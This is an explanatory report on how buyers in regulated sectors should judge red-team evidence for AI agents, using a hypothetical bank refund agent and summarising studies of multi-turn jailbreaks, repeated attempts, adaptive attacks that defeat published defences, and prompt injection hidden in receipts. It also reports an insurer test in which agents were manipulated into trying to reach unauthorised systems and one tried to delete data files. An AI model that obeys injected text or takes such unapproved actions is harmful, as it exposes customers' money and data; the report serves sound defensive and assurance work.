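# Assurance standards for adversarial testing of AI systems in regulated sectors

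## What is adversarial testing of an AI system, and what is assurance?

Adversarial testing of an AI system, or red teaming, is a structured attempt to make the system break its rules or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. Banks, hospitals and public bodies particularly need it because they buy AI systems that attackers will try to manipulate, and they answer to regulators for what those systems do. These buyers want *assurance*, which is justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true, based on evidence that someone has checked.

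Findings from a test become assurance only when they bear on a specific claim and someone competent has reviewed how the tester obtained them. The claim should be one that a tester can try to refute, such as "No customer can obtain a refund above £100 unless a member of staff approves it". A single unapproved refund above £100 would refute it. If the tester can't obtain one, that shows only that one team found no way to do it in the time it had. "The agent is secure" is a poor claim because no test could confirm it.

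### A bank buys a refund agent

Suppose a bank buys a customer-service agent from a vendor. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as writing replies. Another company, the model developer, trained the language model inside it. The vendor wrote the agent's instructions, connected it to the bank's systems and let it read customers' accounts and issue refunds.

Attackers use two main methods. A *jailbreak* is a user's input that makes the model do what its rules forbid, as when a customer invents an emergency to persuade the agent to exceed its refund limit. *Prompt injection* is text, often hidden in a document or web page, that the system wrongly obeys as an instruction. In the bank's case, this text might be in a receipt that a customer uploads or in the reference line of an incoming payment, so the customer may be honest and the attacker may never use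 the chat.

The meaning of "prompt injection" varies. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The June consultation version of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses the term for any manipulation of prompts with malicious content to get round safeguards. This definition includes many jailbreaks, so a buyer who reads "resists prompt injection" in a vendor's brochure should ask which meaning the vendor intended.

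An attacker who gets in can go after data or money. *Data leakage* happens when the agent discloses information, such as another customer's balance, to someone with no right to it. This can also happen by accident. *Unauthorised tool use* happens when the agent takes an action that nobody approved, such as paying a refund into a stranger's account. OWASP (2025), a software-security community, listed hijacked behaviour, misused tools and abused privileges among its top ten risks for agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes privilege abuse as agents reusing, escalating or leaking credentials they have inherited. If the vendor lets the refund agent log in with an account that can open every customer's record, one successful attack may expose them all.

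Testers have already seen this kind of behaviour in finance. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) highlights a case study from the final version of the FSB's practices, published in October 2026. Tests at a large life insurer showed that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. The tests recorded attempts, and for the insurer it is probably more important whether a later permission check would have stopped them.

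### What other tests find, and what they miss

Much of the testing that a vendor will show a bank is not adversarial. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The bank could give the refund agent a thousand past customer queries and count the correct answers. It might discover that the agent misreads the refund policy one time in twenty, but not how the agent responds to a query written to make it fail. Some benchmarks consist of recorded attacks, but they measure resistance only to those attacks, and real attackers can write new ones.

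Model validation is how banks check that a model is sound and fit for its use. In an FSB example, staff at an institution with a new card-fraud model compare its false alarms and misses with those of the old model, check it against later outcomes, look for bias against particular customers, and watch for changes in how fraudsters behave. These checks find errors the model makes in ordinary use, but the staff in the example don't deliberately try to fool it.

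Another of the FSB's examples shows the contrast more clearly, because the same institution does both kinds of testing on the same agent. Staff run the agent through every task it has permission to do, repeatedly and at different times, to catch drift in its performance. Separately, some reviewers try to force it into actions it has no permission for, such as trying to access financial accounts. An agent that does its routine tasks well could still fail this second test.

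An ordinary penetration test is also adversarial, but its testers attack computers, networks and user accounts, and they find unpatched servers, weak passwords and exposed databases. The refund agent could come through such a test with no findings and still hand over the money, because it uses its own valid credentials and the attacker needs no stolen password or software flaw. Conversely, a red team that tests only the chat window will miss the unprotected database where the vendor stores the transcripts. One firm may do both jobs in one engagement, and the bank then needs to know which findings came from which.

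Adversarial testing also does not cover everything that can go wrong. The tests in *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) involve no malicious user. The requests are benign or ambiguous, and harm arises because the agent reasons incorrectly about a complicated environment. At the bank, for example, the agent might give two refunds to an honest customer who has two accounts and a duplicated payment. A red team looking for ways to steal could easily miss this error.

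What sets adversarial testing apart in practice is that the tester reacts. Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *SIRAJ*, describe an automated version for agents whose internals the tester cannot see. Their framework starts from a definition of the agent and generates a varied set of first test cases, spread over different harmful outcomes, different sequences of tool use and different sources of risk. Then it rewrites each attack in the light of what the agent did on earlier attempts. The researchers also trained a small attacking model, with 8 billion parameters, on the structured reasoning of a larger one. This doubled the small model's attack success rate and took it past DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion. That is good news for testing budgets, though it would be odd to assume that only testers will benefit. (Attacks that run over many messages and many attempts raise problems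 of their own.)

### Why testing the model does not settle the matter

The model developer has very likely red-teamed its model, and the vendor may offer those results to the bank. The results are worth reading, but they describe the model in the developer's own test set-up, without the vendor's instructions, the bank's refund tool or the customers' uploaded receipts.

Two versions of the refund agent could use the same model but have different permissions. One can only draft refunds of up to £50, which a member of staff then approves or deletes. The other pays out up to £5,000 immediately and can open any customer's account. The same jailbreak might work on both, but in the first version it only produces a bad draft that staff delete. So a mediocre model can be a reasonable purchase if the system around it is tightly limited, and even a very resistant model can be a bad purchase without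 those limits. Connecting a model to other systems and data also creates openings that testing the model alone would miss. For example, a model that resists pressure from users in a chat may still obey an instruction written in a receipt.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI certification and insurance, made this point to the FSB. Its *Response to Consultation* says that an assessment of the underlying model alone "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled". AIUC has a commercial interest in more assessments of individual deployments, but the argument is sound regardless. Judging a deployment from the model alone risks what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls an *abstraction error*, a wrong conclusion about the whole drawn from a part examined in isolation. That paper is concerned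 with developers of the most capable models, and it would extend assessments further, to the hardware and to how the company makes decisions.

The practical remedy is to write down the *system boundary*, the list of models, prompts, data, tools, permissions and filters that a test covers. AIUC's list adds the agent's memory, its login credentials, any other agents it can call on, the points at which a human must approve something, and limits on amounts and rates. For the refund agent, those last items may matter more than the model. The boundary also helps the bank notice when a test result no longer applies to the product it runs, which can happen when a vendor changes the underlying model. The FSB warns that vendors may do this without adequate notice.

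### Who checks whom

The vocabulary for checking such claims originated with manufactured goods. Its reference text is *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), published by the two bodies that run the worldwide system of standards. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something fulfils *specified requirements*, which are needs or expectations that somebody has stated. The main terms apply to the refund agent as follows.

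| Term | Meaning in ISO/IEC 17000 | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining a characteristic of something by following a procedure | A tester makes 500 attack attempts under agreed rules and counts the refunds |
| Inspection | Examining something and determining whether it conforms, if need be by professional judgement | A specialist reads through the agent's permissions and judges them too wide |
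| Audit | Obtaining relevant information and evaluating objectively how far something fulfils the requirements | An auditor compares test records, logs and fixes with a written standard |
| Attestation | Issuing a statement, after a decision, that something fulfils the requirements | Somebody signs a statement that the agent meets the standard |
| Certification | Attestation by a third party | An outside body issues a certificate for the agent |
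| Accreditation | Third-party attestation that an assessing body is competent, impartial and consistent | A recognised authority vouches for the laboratory or the certifier |

Red teaming fits this scheme a little awkwardly. Running a scripted set of attacks is testing, but when a skilled person improvises for two weeks and then gives an opinion, the work is closer to inspection. A buyer can't expect the result of that work to be as repeatable as a laboratory measurement.

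In the full arrangement, the tester attacks the agent and passes the results to an auditor, who evaluates them against requirements set beforehand. A certification body, which often employs the auditor, reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue a certificate. An accreditation body has assessed the competence of the certification body and perhaps of the testing laboratory. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board does this work. It accredits laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025 and product certifiers against ISO/IEC 17065, among other standards, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity Assessment Vocabulary Released*. The regulator decides what legal weight, if any, the certificate carries. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a separate role for government wherever regulatory requirements are involved.

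Any of these links can be missing. An accreditation body may get its authority from government, from contracts or merely from market acceptance, and a firm can issue certificates without being accredited. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still calling for an accreditation programme for auditors of the most advanced AI. ISO's *Conformity assessment* makes clear that ISO itself certifies nobody, so the label "ISO-certified" does not identify who issued the certificate.

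Even a complete chain supports a fairly narrow conclusion. Accreditation concerns the laboratory's competence and gives the bank no direct evidence about the agent. A certificate applies only within its *scope*, which may not include the refund tool. ISO/IEC also note that an attestation alone gives no contractual or legal guarantee. The body that issued the certificate repeats its checks to keep it valid, a process the standard calls *surveillance*, and can suspend or withdraw it if the product no longer conforms.

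Assessments also differ in how the assessor is related to the product. A first-party assessment comes from whoever provides the product, here the vendor. A second-party assessment comes from someone with an interest in using it, here the bank. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, work by an outside consultant acting on the vendor's behalf and under its control is still first-party, although in everyday speech a test is "third-party" if the tester belongs to neither the vendor nor the buyer. A vendor can therefore hire a reputable security firm, dictate what it may attack, and advertise a "third-party test" that doesn't meet the standard's definition.

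According to the table in ANSI's *Conformity assessment approaches*, only third parties can provide certification and accreditation. First, second and third parties can all carry out testing, and first-party testing has advantages. The vendor's own red team can read the agent's instructions, study its logs and try a fix the same afternoon. But the bank can conclude less from that team's report than from an independent one.

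### The buyer's problem

The vendor knows far more about the refund agent than the bank does. The FSB reports that large international banks describe "information gaps" with outside AI suppliers about training data, model details and what the vendor does with the bank's own data. The vendor may have gaps too, since it bought the model from someone else. The vendor also controls access, so an outside tester normally needs its consent to see the agent's instructions or to attack a realistic copy of the agent. It also has an interest in a good result, which helps sell the product.

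Brundage and colleagues describe the same pattern among model developers. When developers let outsiders see non-public information, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Outsiders working from public information can seldom tell whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess or certify AI, so they are not neutral about the need for outside assessment. Brundage and colleagues accept that some secrecy is legitimate, since full disclosure could expose trade secrets or help attackers, so they want auditors to see confidential material under secure conditions instead of asking companies to publish everything.

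A bank remains accountable for what a vendor's AI does even though the bank did not build it. Banks in the FSB's account call this the "accountability gap". The FSB's practices are voluntary, and following them does not release a bank from its obligations under local law. The FSB suggests that a bank that cannot get enough information can do more of its own testing before launch, limit the agent to low-risk work, supervise it more closely or obtain warranties and indemnities from the vendor. An indemnity may recover money lost through refunds, but the bank would still have to explain to the regulator why it deployed the agent. If none of these measures reduces the risk to a level the bank has decided to tolerate, it can decline to use the product.

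AIUC's reply to the FSB uses an unauthorised refund as a worked example of the evidence a bank would want when making that choice. The agent must use only approved tools, within set authority and transaction limits. The vendor shows how it has configured those limits and produces records of the agent's tool calls. An independent tester then attempts unauthorised actions and tries to reach restricted data. The report sets out the pass criteria, findings, fixes, retests and remaining risk. AIUC leaves the decision about that risk to the bank, not the assessor or the vendor.

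## Why test over many turns, many attempts and several rounds?

A vendor that advertises "multi-round" red teaming of its refund agent could mean any of four things. Its testers may have spread an attack over several messages in one conversation (a *multi-turn attack*). They may have tried for the same goal many times, each time in a new conversation. They may have changed their methods after seeing how the agent and its filters responded, as an *adaptive attacker* does. Or the vendor may have fixed the flaws the testers found and asked them to attack again, a cycle called a *test round*.

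A test can include any one of these without the others. For example, a script that sends the same 500 messages to the agent every month makes many attempts, but it doesn't hold a conversation or change its approach after a refusal. The bank would want all four because they expose different weaknesses. Long conversations show whether the agent gives in to gradually increasing pressure. Repeated attempts reveal rare failures that a single attempt would probably miss. An adaptive attacker can find out whether a defence stops a whole kind of attack or only the examples its designers had seen. Without a retest, the bank can't tell whether a repair worked.

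### Many messages in one conversation

By 2024 several published defences had cut the success rate of automated attacks to almost nothing, but their designers had mostly tested them against single-message attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four of these defences in ordinary conversation. At Scale AI, an AI data company, experienced red teamers tried to get answers to 240 harmful requests from a public benchmark, working through a chat window with no view of the model's internals. Each person had at most 30 minutes per request. A second person could start from scratch if the first only partly succeeded, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. Human reviewers and then a language model checked the results.

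The researchers also ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. On the three defences that allowed a direct comparison, the humans' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than this combined rate. Against the fourth, Cygnet, the humans succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks, but Li and colleagues warn that the two set-ups differ. A successful attack took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and about 92% of the successes needed more than one message.

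Conversation may not account for the whole gap between the human and automated results. The human attackers also adapted to what the model wrote, and on some requests they had a second or third try. The study never limited people to a single message, so its results can't be used to separate the effect of more turns from the effect of human ingenuity. The change in rankings is probably more useful to a buyer. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than another of the defences, yet the red teamers broke Cygnet more often. A bank choosing between the two on their automated single-message scores could easily have bought the one more vulnerable to human attackers.

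Those defences protected a small 2024 model, and current models are much harder to break, but single-message and multi-turn tests still reveal different weaknesses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the developer's own report on testing the model, describes a slight drop in single-message results, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In multi-turn tests, the model improved in conversations about biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and on influence operations.

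### Many attempts at one goal

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may work on the tenth try. Some developers now publish results by number of attempts. Anthropic did so for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, using a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK and US government AI testing institutes and several developers. It has 37 scenarios in which the attacker tries to do things such as leak private data or move money. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from public competitions, favouring those that worked on several models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

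| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The strongest model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. Comparisons across developers are rough because it is unclear whether the rival models had extra safeguards switched on.

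These rates are much lower than those of a year earlier. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an earlier Gray Swan test of that model found attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The rate rose more slowly than it would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, presumably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard.

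An average over scenarios can also hide where failures are concentrated. Most of Fable 5.1's failures came when the agent operated a computer through its screen, where the failure rate at 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding. The gap was wider for the older Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model worked through a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

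It is easy to confuse the share of attempts that succeed with the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In another of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With filters for injected instructions switched on, 0.39% of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but the attacker got through at least once in 11 of the 40 scenarios. A vendor could truthfully quote either figure. The bank should look closely at the second, since a thief needs only one refund to go through.

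Anthropic considers 200 attempts deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment and are more likely to be noticed with repeated attempts. That is a fair point about someone who repeatedly attacks the refund agent from a single account, but it is weaker for prompt injection, where, as Anthropic also points out, one malicious email can go to a thousand inboxes. An attacker could similarly spread attempts over the payments of many honest customers, so that no single customer appears to be doing anything repeatedly. The number of attempts a test should allow therefore depends on how many the bank's own monitoring would let through, which the bank is better placed than the vendor to know.

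### Attackers who adapt

The most cited evidence on adaptation is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using either a fixed set of known attacks or generic automated ones not tailored to the defence. The new attackers had large computing budgets and revised their attempts based on the results. The researchers used several kinds of automated attack and ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

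Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that work by adding or rearranging instructions had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but they let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Three of four filters that scan text for attacks failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Against another defence, MELON, the automated attack's success rate rose from 76% with no information about how the defence worked to 95% with full information.

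Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be beaten at all, so a bank shouldn't read these figures as forecasts. They picked whichever attack they thought most likely to work on each defence, and against the filters their attacker could see a confidence score that a bank's customer would normally never see. They deliberately left aside the cost of an attack, which matters to a bank. A defence that takes several days of expensive computing to beat may be good enough to protect a £100 refund. They still think filters are worth having, because filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

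The study's main lesson has held up on commercial models in 2026. Anthropic cites it as a reason not to rely on fixed benchmarks, and the company's own results for Fable 5.1 illustrate the problem. Its 200-attempt coding tests used Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. These are the results without the filters for injected instructions.

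| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts that succeeded | Earlier attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeeded | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

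Changing only the attacker reversed the ranking of the two models. Opus 5 looked more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 against the earlier Shade attacker, but clearly less resistant against the stronger one. A success rate therefore means little unless the report also describes the attacker. With the filters on, the stronger attacker's success rate fell to 12.80% against Fable 5.1 and 18.21% against Opus 5, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5.

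The 56.87% in the Fable 5.1 row is a combined result for two models. When a safety classifier (a separate model that screens requests) detects a possible cyberattack, the product passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the stronger test, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, with none from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The combined figure is the relevant one for someone buying the product as tested, because users get both models. It would mislead a buyer whose vendor had set up the fallback differently, which is one more reason to write down the system boundary.

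Anthropic also reports that no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in browser tests with the strongest safeguards on, across ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios. That is encouraging, but the testers reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who had practised on Fable 5.1 and its safeguards might have done better.

### One cycle of repair and retest

Suppose testers make 400 attempts on the bank's refund agent, and 12 of those attempts obtain a refund above £100 without staff approval. All 12 rely on text inside uploaded receipts. The vendor saves the transcripts, adds the 12 wordings to a filter and runs the same 12 attacks again. They all fail, and the vendor reports that it has fixed every finding.

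The agent still obeys instructions in receipts, however, and the next attacker will phrase them differently. Rerunning only the failed prompts rewards the vendor for blocking those wordings, which is usually the easiest and least useful fix. Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale. One of the defences they broke was an instruction that its designers had tuned against earlier attacks, and new attacks succeeded against it 98% of the time.

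Old attacks still belong in a retest, because real attackers reuse them. 0DIN, a security company with its own scanning tool, ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks against three Claude models and found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because the company lost access to the model before it had finished. The decline is real progress, but only against known attacks. An updated test can evidently make the same model look much weaker. In July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September it was 4.8%, on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, though some test settings may also have changed.

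A better repair at the bank would take the decision away from the model by having the payment system reject any refund above £100 without staff approval. The testers would then repeat the 12 original attacks and spend a similar effort on new ones, knowing how the repair works. They would also try related goals. For example, they might check whether the limit applies to the total refunded on an order or only to each payment. If a new attack succeeded, the vendor would make another repair and the testers would repeat the process.

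The retest also needs to include legitimate requests. An agent that refused every refund would pass every attack test, and a filter that blocks suspicious wordings in receipts will probably catch some honest customers too. The bank can run the same set of genuine requests before and after the repair and compare the refusals. Anthropic tests its coding agent in a similar way, running 61 malicious requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones ten times each. Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. Opus 5 refused fewer of the malicious ones, 83.6%, but helped with 99.7% of the permitted ones. Which result is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose to accept more false alarms for a while to get a wider safety margin against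 jailbreaks.

No number of rounds can prove that a system has no remaining weaknesses, so the bank and the vendor have to agree beforehand how much new testing must find nothing before they stop. The contract should also say who pays for the retests. When the product changes, they have to reconsider whether the testing is sufficient. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, treat red teaming as a recurring activity, especially after a structural revision of the application.

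### Automated and human testers

Repeating these tests by hand would be slow and expensive. In the Scale AI study, a single half-hour attempt at each of 240 requests against four defences could take up to 480 hours, not counting second attempts or reviews. Shade's 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios total 8,000 runs per model, and Gray Swan can repeat them for every new release. Srivastava and colleagues say human testers can also be inconsistent and overlook some kinds of attack. Their review, from the responsible-AI office of the IT company Infosys, favours automation for speed and coverage, with people in charge of strategy.

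Humans have found attacks that automated search missed. When Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with the participants in their competition on a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, taken together, 100%. The comparison favours the humans, because there were hundreds of them and a success by any one counted. It also dates from 2025, and Shade, a stronger automated attacker, suggests that such tools have improved a lot since. Shade draws on what human attackers have learned, so the two approaches are merging.

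Red teamers need subject knowledge as well as skill in attacking models. When Li and colleagues asked their red teamers to extract specialist biological knowledge, people without that background struggled to do it in half an hour, and the researchers had to drop the time limit. A team testing the refund agent should likewise include someone who knows how refund fraud works. Similarly, Srivastava and colleagues argue that automated tests of a banking chatbot need attacks that concern banking for the score to be meaningful.

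Testing also needs people to judge the results. Automated graders are themselves AI models, and an attack can fool the grader into recording a success that never happened. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. At the bank, a tester can do a simpler check by looking at the ledger to see whether the money moved.

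## What do the numbers in a red-team report prove?

Suppose testers set 40 goals for an attack on the bank's refund agent, such as obtaining a refund above £100 without staff approval or reading another customer's balance. They make 25 attempts at each goal, 1,000 in all, and 30 succeed. Of those successes, 18 are on one badly defended goal and 12 are spread across five others. No attempt succeeds on the other 34 goals.

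An *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under stated conditions. A vendor could report either figure from the same data set.

| What the vendor counts | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |
| Successful attempts, leaving out the worst goal because the vendor has since repaired it | 12 of 975 | 1.2% |
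| Goals that fell at the first attempt | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
| Goals that fell at least once in 25 attempts | 6 of 40 | 15% |

All four are correct. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the term "attack success rate" is misleading, because it suggests a share of attacks, while published rates usually give the share of goals achieved. They also found that studies often define the rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their released code. A bank could therefore receive a rate of 3% from one vendor and 15% from another for identical results.

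### From one attempt to many

The per-goal rate depends on how many attempts the testers made. If every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1% and the testers make 100 attempts, that chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Another system might fail on 1% of the attacker's goals every time and never on the rest. Its per-attempt failure rate is also 1%, but the share of goals broken stays at 1% however long the attacker continues, because repeating an attempt never changes the result. If a report gives only the per-attempt rate, readers can't tell which of the two systems it describes.

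Real systems fall between the two. In the refund example, the formula with p = 3% and k = 25 predicts that attacks would achieve 53% of the goals, but they achieved only 15%. In the earlier Gray Swan test, Claude Opus 4.5's rate reached only 63% after a hundred attempts, while the formula gives 99% based on its single-attempt rate. When goals differ in difficulty, the right method is to calculate 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for each goal, using its own p, and average the results. That average can never exceed the result of applying the formula to the overall per-attempt rate. So a bank that has only the overall rate can use the formula as a worst case, provided that the attacker doesn't learn between attempts. If the attacker does learn, p rises and the formula no longer gives an upper limit.

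Extrapolating from a few attempts per goal to many can produce large errors. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) tested this on ordinary tasks, including mathematics and science questions, by estimating repeated success over 60 trials from only 5. Plugging each task's observed success rate into a formula gave average errors of about 13 to 15 percentage points. Modelling how success rates varied across tasks cut the errors to between 1.4 and 6.6 points. The tasks were not attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks. Five failed attempts at a goal can't show whether attackers would never reach it or would reach it one time in twenty.

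### What a clean result shows

Vendors particularly like to report that no attack succeeded. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 attempts without a success, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%, meaning that a system with a true rate of 1% or more would produce no successes in 300 attempts at most about one time in twenty. A single success in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

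Kaur (2026), who works at a security vendor's research lab, derives the same threshold in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, with an exact figure of 299 clean trials at a 1% rate. The paper is partly a reply to Chouldechova and colleagues. Kaur accepts their criticisms but rejects the conclusion some people draw, that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. A clean result supports a claim about fairly common failures, and the tester can calculate beforehand how common they must be.

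The bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. If the testers wrote 300 chat messages, the 1% bound does not cover text inside uploaded receipts. The bound also requires the attacks to be independent, which they rarely are in red-team data. Testers often produce many attacks by rewording a few ideas, and a filter that catches one wording of a forged receipt will probably catch many of the others.

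Survey statisticians have a standard adjustment for grouped samples. If n prompts come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, the prompts carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 5,000 prompts in groups of 100 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so they are equivalent to about 460 independent prompts. If none of the 5,000 succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would be roughly 0.65%, rather than the 0.06% that the rule of three gives for 5,000 independent prompts.

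Spreading the same 5,000 prompts over 1,000 ideas, with five wordings of each, would give the equivalent of about 3,570 independent prompts. So a tester who wants more information should look for new ideas before writing more variants. When no attack succeeds, the tester can't estimate the correlation between wordings of the same idea from the results, because every prompt had the same outcome. The tester then has to take a value from earlier tests in which some attacks worked, and the report should say which value and why.

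NIST's *New Report*, which introduces its February 2026 publication AI 800-3, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the fixed set is only a sample of that population. A significant difference between two models on the fixed set can therefore be insignificant for the population. NIST recommends considering mixed models, a statistical method that separates variation between questions from inconsistency in answers to the same question. It demonstrated the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

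By making more attempts at the same 40 goals, the bank would learn more about how the refund agent handles those goals. It would learn much less about how the agent handles goals outside the list, which a thief could choose.

### Errors by the judge

The ledger shows whether a refund went through. Deciding whether a reply disclosed something confidential or gave forbidden advice takes judgement, and an AI model often makes that judgement when a test produces thousands of replies. The quality of this judge depends on its *sensitivity*, the share of successful attacks that it detects, and its *specificity*, the share of failed attacks that it records as failures.

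Suppose the judge reports that 5% of attempts succeeded, and that its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 98%. The observed rate mixes detected successes with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the corrected success rate is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.88, or about 3.4%. In 1,000 attempts, the judge would flag 50 as successes, of which about 31 would be real and 19 false, and it would miss about three real ones. Epidemiologists have long used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge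 Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge.

Somebody has to label a sample of replies by hand to estimate the specificity, and the uncertainty in that estimate can be large. If the judge raised 4 false alarms on 200 replies that a person had marked as failed attacks, the estimated specificity is 98%, but the real false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The corrected success rate is still close to 5% if the false-alarm rate is 0.5%, but falls to zero if it is 5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because it then involves dividing by a small number. It adds that reusing one calibration for several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them.

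False alarms distort per-goal rates the most. A judge with 98% specificity that scores 100 failed attempts at a goal has an 87% chance of recording at least one success, if its mistakes are independent. A system that resisted every attempt could then appear to have failed on most goals. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) therefore says that testers should validate the whole procedure, including how it selects among responses, as well as the judge's accuracy on single replies.

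Their own results show how far judges can disagree. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the responses in three ways. Attacks that translated requests into languages with little training data succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a keyword check, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 62.7% according to a classifier and 2.7% according to an AI judge following detailed scoring instructions. When the researchers read 50 of the replies from one model, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The keyword check had counted these as successes. On another attack, the classifier recorded no successes and the AI judge recorded 37.3%, so the classifier was not consistently more lenient.

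*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers, found that researchers often take their success criteria from earlier datasets or judges without stating them. It also scored the same outputs with eight judges, and in one comparison the choice of judge and cutoff changed which of two models looked more robust.

### When can a buyer compare two rates?

Chouldechova and colleagues compare red teaming with a clinical trial. A trial can't show that a new drug is better by comparing two-year survival on it with three-year survival on the old one. They argue that conclusions drawn from published attack success rates often rest on similarly mismatched comparisons. For a comparison to be sound, they say, the quantities must be comparable (*conceptual coherence*) and the reported numbers must measure those quantities accurately (*measurement validity*).

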